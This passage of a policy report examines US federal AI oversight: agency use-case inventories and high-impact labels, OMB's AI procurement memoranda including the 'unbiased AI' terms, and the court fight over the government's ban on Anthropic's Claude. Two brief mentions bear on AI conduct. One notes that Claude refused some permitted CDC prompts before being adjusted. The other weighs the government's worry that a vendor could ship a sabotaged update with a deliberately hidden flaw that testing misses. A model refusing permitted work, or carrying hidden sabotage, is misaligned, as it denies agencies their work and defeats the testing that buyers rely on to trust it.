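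For most deployed high-impact systems, the public could not confirm from the inventory that all the safeguards existed. But neither tally measures what agencies had done by the deadline. An agency may have tested a system and left the field blank, or posted its answers in January and finished the work in March. EPA first posted its inventory on 10 February and added newer files on 7 April and 4 May, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), so its latest version came out after OMB's dataset.

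Waivers are even harder to track because OMB's inventory form has no field for them. Agencies had to post summaries of them on their own websites by 3 April, but the combined dataset cannot show how many missing safeguards a chief AI officer had waived.

Friedler told FedScoop that VA had explained its risk management in more detail in 2024. She said VA might still be taking the same care, but that the less detailed entries gave her "a lot less confidence" that it was. VA has nearly half of all high-impact uses, so its entries affect what the inventories show across government more than any other agency's.

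Agencies can also avoid the safeguards by removing a use's high-impact designation. FedScoop found that several agencies revised their inventories around the deadline, in some cases removing the designation. This can be legitimate. For example, NASA initially identified three uses as potentially high-impact, but Dooren said a thorough assessment showed they did not meet the criteria.

The combined inventory has 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact but determined not to be, according to OMB data cited by both AI Analytics and FedScoop. Many agencies said this was because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, a test Wirtschafter called "extremely narrow." The 445 high-impact uses are 12% of the inventory, down from 16% for rights- and safety-impacting uses in 2024. Including the 110 would raise the share to about 15%, so the new category accounts for most of the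 drop.

Wirtschafter also matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Of those that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, while eight others gained one. This is decent evidence against wholesale relabeling, although the matching covers only 207 of the 351 uses flagged in 2024. Consistent ID numbers would have made the comparison much easier, but in both years OMB let agencies delete the ID column from their public files.

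### Law enforcement

The classification matters a great deal in law enforcement, because an error can lead to an investigation or a longer stay in prison, and agencies have real reasons for secrecy. AI Analytics counts 130 high-impact uses in this area. The Justice Department labeled 114 of its 314 uses high-impact, down from 124 rights- or safety-impacting uses out of 240 a year earlier. Brookings found 32 downgraded uses, nine of them in Justice Department law enforcement. Some of the downgraded tools sort threats reported to FBI field offices or support investigations.

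Two parts of the Department of Homeland Security described the role of AI output in similar terms but classified the uses differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement determined that uses presumed to be high-impact were not when the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection labeled uses high-impact while noting that the output was not the "sole basis" for action. These positions may be consistent, since an output can be the principal basis for a decision without being the only one. But the inventory does not give enough detail to tell whether the tools differ or whether officials only read the rules differently.

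A Justice Department tool called PATTERN predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, and Brookings notes that it has been linked to decisions about eligibility for early release. Two offices listed what appears to be this tool, one as high-impact and the other as not high-impact. Neither entry describes any safeguards.

FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the Justice Department says its inventory omits some information because of legal and policy restrictions on sharing. The department has good reason to withhold details that would help suspects avoid detection. The case for withholding whether anyone tested a system or reviewed it independently is much weaker, since a yes or no would rarely help a criminal. OMB's rule that agencies should remove only the sensitive details also supports publishing those answers.

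### The next inventory

As of early December 2026, OMB does not appear to have published instructions for the 2026 inventory. It issued the 2024 instructions in August 2024 and circulated a first version of the 2025 instructions to agencies in June 2025. It is still unclear whether OMB will ask about safeguards during pilots or add waivers to the form.

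## The rules for buying AI

Vendors supply many of the systems in the inventories, and an agency can test or inspect a vendor's system only as far as the contract allows. If the contract for a hiring tool does not mention test results, the vendor can refuse to share them, and the agency may be unable to complete its impact assessment. *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024), a White House fact sheet on OMB's first memorandum on buying AI, says that successful use of commercial AI requires responsible procurement.

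*Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-24-18; Young, 2024) set the first rules for buying AI. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025) replaced them. Neither memorandum covers national security systems, purchases by intelligence agencies, or common commercial products that include some AI, such as a word processor that suggests text.

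### Two start dates and a gap

M-24-18 hardly had time to affect ordinary purchases. Young told agencies to identify their contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI by 1 November 2024 and make them comply with the memo by 1 December. For all other AI, the rules applied to solicitations (requests for bids) and contract renewals starting 180 days after the memo's date, on 23 March 2025. Vought rescinded the memo 11 days later.

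M-25-22 had its own 180-day delay, so it applied to new solicitations and renewals only from 30 September 2025. Read together, the two memos left almost six months in which neither set of contract terms applied to a new AI purchase, though ordinary procurement and privacy law still did. Agencies had until 29 December 2025 to update their internal buying procedures, three months after the contract rules took effect.

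### From planning to exit

Under M-25-22, an agency buying the résumé-screening tool from the earlier example first convenes a team with expertise in areas such as contracting, cybersecurity, privacy and civil rights. The team lists the likely risks and initially determines whether the tool will be high-impact. In a footnote to the memo, Vought described high-impact AI as AI that serves as "the primary basis" for a decision, but the definition he cited, in M-25-21, uses the phrase "a principal basis." A contracting official who read only the footnote would apply a narrower test.

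Young also required a cross-functional team, and told chief AI officers to report their progress to OMB and submit a plan for coordinating AI purchases. Vought kept the team but dropped the progress report and the plan, so OMB has less information about whether agencies changed how they buy AI.

The agency then looks at what is on the market, ideally by watching vendors demonstrate their products in realistic conditions. Where practicable, it must tell bidders in the solicitation that the planned use is high-impact and what documentation they will have to provide. Agencies had the same duty in 2024, but Young gave them much more help with what to ask for. She listed eight kinds of information to consider for risky uses, including accuracy for different demographic groups, the source of the training data, and any overlap between the training and test data, which can inflate a model's test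 scores. Vought asked only for enough description to complete the impact assessment. An experienced buyer can work with that, and a small vendor may face less paperwork, but an official buying AI for the first time may not know which questions to ask.

Before choosing a winner, the agency must test the proposed products as far as practicable. The contract must allow for regular monitoring, for instance every quarter. Both directors told agencies to run independent evaluations on their own data, keep that data from the vendor where possible, and make it resemble the data the system will process in use. For the résumé tool, the test data could be past applications that the vendor has never seen. If the vendor does the testing instead, it must, where practicable, give enough detail for someone else to verify the results.

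The contract also sets out what the agency and the vendor each own. Young recommended a permanent ban on using an agency's inputs and the resulting outputs to train public or commercial AI. Vought kept the ban for non-public data, unless the agency explicitly consents, and required contract terms on data to follow the agency's policy. Without that consent, the vendor should not use applicants' résumés to improve a product it sells to other employers. It may keep agency data only when the contract's purpose reasonably requires it.

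Vought also kept the protection against vendor lock-in, where switching suppliers becomes too expensive. Contracts must address the transfer of knowledge to agency staff, the portability of data and models, rights to code written under the contract, and clear prices. As soon as an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should agree with the vendor on the format of its data and on when its access will end. On competition, Young strongly encouraged agencies to favor vendors with open interfaces, open-source licenses and uniform public prices. Vought kept almost the same list but moved it to a footnote.

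Several other terms changed more.

| Subject | M-24-18 (2024) | M-25-22 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious AI incidents | Vendor reports within 72 hours or another timely period, where practicable | No specific rule |
| New AI features | Agency should require advance notice | Agency should consider requiring it |
| Disclosure of testing | Contract must not prohibit it | Contract must not prohibit internal disclosure |
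| Fees for moving data out | None, where practicable | Not mentioned |
| General-purpose generative AI | Labels on realistic output, filters for illegal content, results of adversarial testing | No specific terms; OMB to write a "playbook" |
| Facial recognition | Vendor submits to government accuracy tests, where practicable | No specific terms; OMB to write a "playbook" |
| American AI | No preference | Agencies to "maximize" its use |
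| Safeguards for risky uses | Contract must support those in M-24-10 | Contract must support those in M-25-21 |

The loss of incident reporting is probably the most serious of these. A vendor may learn of a fault from another customer long before the agency's own monitoring detects it, and M-25-22 does not call for a contract clause requiring the vendor to tell the agency. The narrower rule on disclosure also lets a vendor negotiate terms that keep poor test results from the public.

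The preference for American AI is hard to apply when choosing between bids. M-25-22 sets no price advantage for American products and does not define them, which leaves unclear whether a US company's product qualifies, since it may be built on a model that a foreign company trained. The preference guides an agency's priorities but would not by itself decide who wins a contract.

### "Unbiased AI" terms

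M-26-04, issued on 11 December 2025, added requirements for large language models, which generate text in reply to a user's prompt. It carries out Order 14319 and sets two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas." Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

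Vought told agencies to request four things from every vendor of a language model:

- an acceptable use policy, which explains what customers may and may not do with the model;
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes matters such as training, known risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

Agencies can ask for more if the planned use calls for it. They might request the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), bias test results, details of any training outside the United States, or details of any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign regulator. They should avoid demanding a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior.

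The requirements applied to new solicitations immediately. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. Where practicable, they should also add the terms to existing contracts before extending them. Contracts should make the terms material to eligibility and payment, so that an agency can terminate for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under Order 14319, agencies must also charge the vendor for removing the model if the vendor has not fixed the problem within a reasonable time. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless it is extended.

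Trump makes his case for these rules in the order itself, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). He cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, and a model that refused to celebrate white people's achievements but celebrated those of other groups. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate private AI but must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. The argument is fair as far as it goes, because any customer can insist on accurate answers, and a federal employee who asks for a historical summary should not have to guess at the developer's politics.

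Neutrality is hard to define. Trump's order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among its concepts, though researchers study both empirically. Vought left that example out of M-26-04, which makes the wording more even-handed but doesn't make neutrality easier to measure. One test he suggested is to give a model pairs of prompts on political topics and compare the answers. The result depends on who chooses the pairs, and M-26-04 sets no passing score. The principles of truthfulness and neutrality can also conflict. If one party makes a false claim and the other a true one, a truthful model will treat them differently, and some users will call that bias.

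In practice, the rules mostly require disclosure, which is easier to check than fairness. Trump's order lets vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing ideological judgments, and an official can confirm that a vendor supplied its system prompt without judging whether the model is fair. Hickok (2026), writing two weeks after the March deadline, objected that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and provides only weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The text supports both criticisms, though agencies can still use their rights under M-25-22 to run their own tests. M-26-04 does not require agencies to publish their clauses or report violations to OMB, so it creates no central record of how they have applied it.

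### The removal of Anthropic's products

The biggest dispute over an AI contract in 2026 concerned Anthropic's limits on military use of its Claude models. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted its contract to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to accept, and it refused the day before the deadline.

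On 27 February Trump wrote on social media that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, though agencies like the Defense Department would have six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk.

Trump's post cited no law. The Defense Department relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and on section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which lets the secretary of defense exclude a supplier from national security systems because an adversary might sabotage them. The federal court for the Northern District of California noted that section 3252 does not let the secretary bar a company from serving other agencies, so the designation under that section could not justify a ban at the Treasury or the State Department.

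Agencies complied quickly anyway. GSA told them that USAi, its shared AI service, would immediately suspend all Anthropic models, and OPM blocked access to Claude. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP." On 2 March, HHS asked employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives," which M-25-22 encourages agencies to start doing before they sign a contract.

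The episode showed how little the buying rules constrain a president. Under M-25-22 and M-26-04, an agency might drop a vendor for poor performance, rising costs, changed needs or a refusal to correct biased output. The court found that agency after agency instead said it was carrying out Trump's directive. M-26-04 also treats an acceptable use policy as a routine document that every vendor should supply, but the Defense Department treated the limits in Anthropic's policy as part of a security threat. The department broke no OMB rule by doing so, because M-26-04 does not cover national security systems, but that exemption does not explain a ban at civilian agencies.

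Civilian agencies could deal with a vendor's restrictions in an ordinary way, by working with the vendor. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model suitable for the agency's work, and the court found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

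Defense Department officials first warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The company produced unrebutted evidence that it could not reach a model after delivery, and the government then argued instead that the company might supply a sabotaged update. Buyers can reduce that risk by testing each new version before they use it, as the department already did and as Vought encouraged civilian agencies to do. Testing could miss a flaw that a vendor had hidden on purpose, but that is a reason for caution with any AI supplier. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other models whose workings are opaque.

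In April, OMB began "setting up protocols" to let agencies use Mythos, a new Anthropic model, according to news reports cited by the Northern District of California. Anthropic had released Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly started to deploy it. Judge Rita Lin saw these contacts as inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. They are also the clearest sign of how OMB handled access to the newest models in 2026, since its AI memoranda set general conditions for use and purchase but contain no procedure for models offered only to selected customers.

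On 26 March the Northern District of California (2026) temporarily barred the agencies that Anthropic had sued from carrying out Trump's directive. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused section 3252. She found that eight civilian agencies, including GSA, OPM and the Treasury, had issued termination orders without legal authority. The record did not show a final decision by five others, including HHS and NASA. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left agencies free to end their contracts with the company by lawful means.

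The government won the case on the 2018 act on 25 September, when a D.C. Circuit panel voted 2-1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold the department's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably grant one, because it had reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive since 2018. The two judgments are compatible. The Defense Department may keep Claude out of its own systems under the 2018 act, but the government may not use Trump's directive to enforce a ban at civilian agencies.

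### Government-wide deals and contract data

GSA has also negotiated discounted AI deals for the whole government. In August 2025, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to offer Claude to all three branches, six months before it suspended the company's models. Such deals save each agency from negotiating alone, but they concentrate risk, because one decision at GSA can cut off many users at once. They are also somewhat at odds with M-25-22, in which Vought suggested favoring vendors that avoid bulk pricing and exclusive discounts. A low introductory price can produce the lock-in that the memo warns about if thousands of employees build their work around one chatbot before the discount ends.

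Better information about prices and use would help agencies judge these offers. In *Reinforcing Transparency, Accountability, and Oversight of Federal Technology* (M-26-10), Vought (2026) told agencies to ask their current technology vendors what they charge and how much staff use the products. New contracts must require vendors to disclose this information and must not limit how agencies share it with each other. An agency could then see whether it was paying more than another agency for the same AI service, or paying for licenses that nobody used. Young had tried to stop vendors from restricting the sharing of prices in M-24-18, but M-25-22 dropped that rule. M-26-10 partly restored it for technology as a whole.

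M-26-10 also let the federal CIO's office monitor purchases more closely. The CIOs of CFO Act agencies, except the Defense Department, had to submit monthly reports of every technology contract they personally approved, along with contracts for online public services that their deputies approved. In *Cutting the Waste*, Barbaccia said that CIOs were "responsible for interrogating every IT purchase." The sixth and last scheduled report was due on 10 October 2026, though OMB could extend the requirement. The duty to collect vendors' prices and usage figures has no end date.
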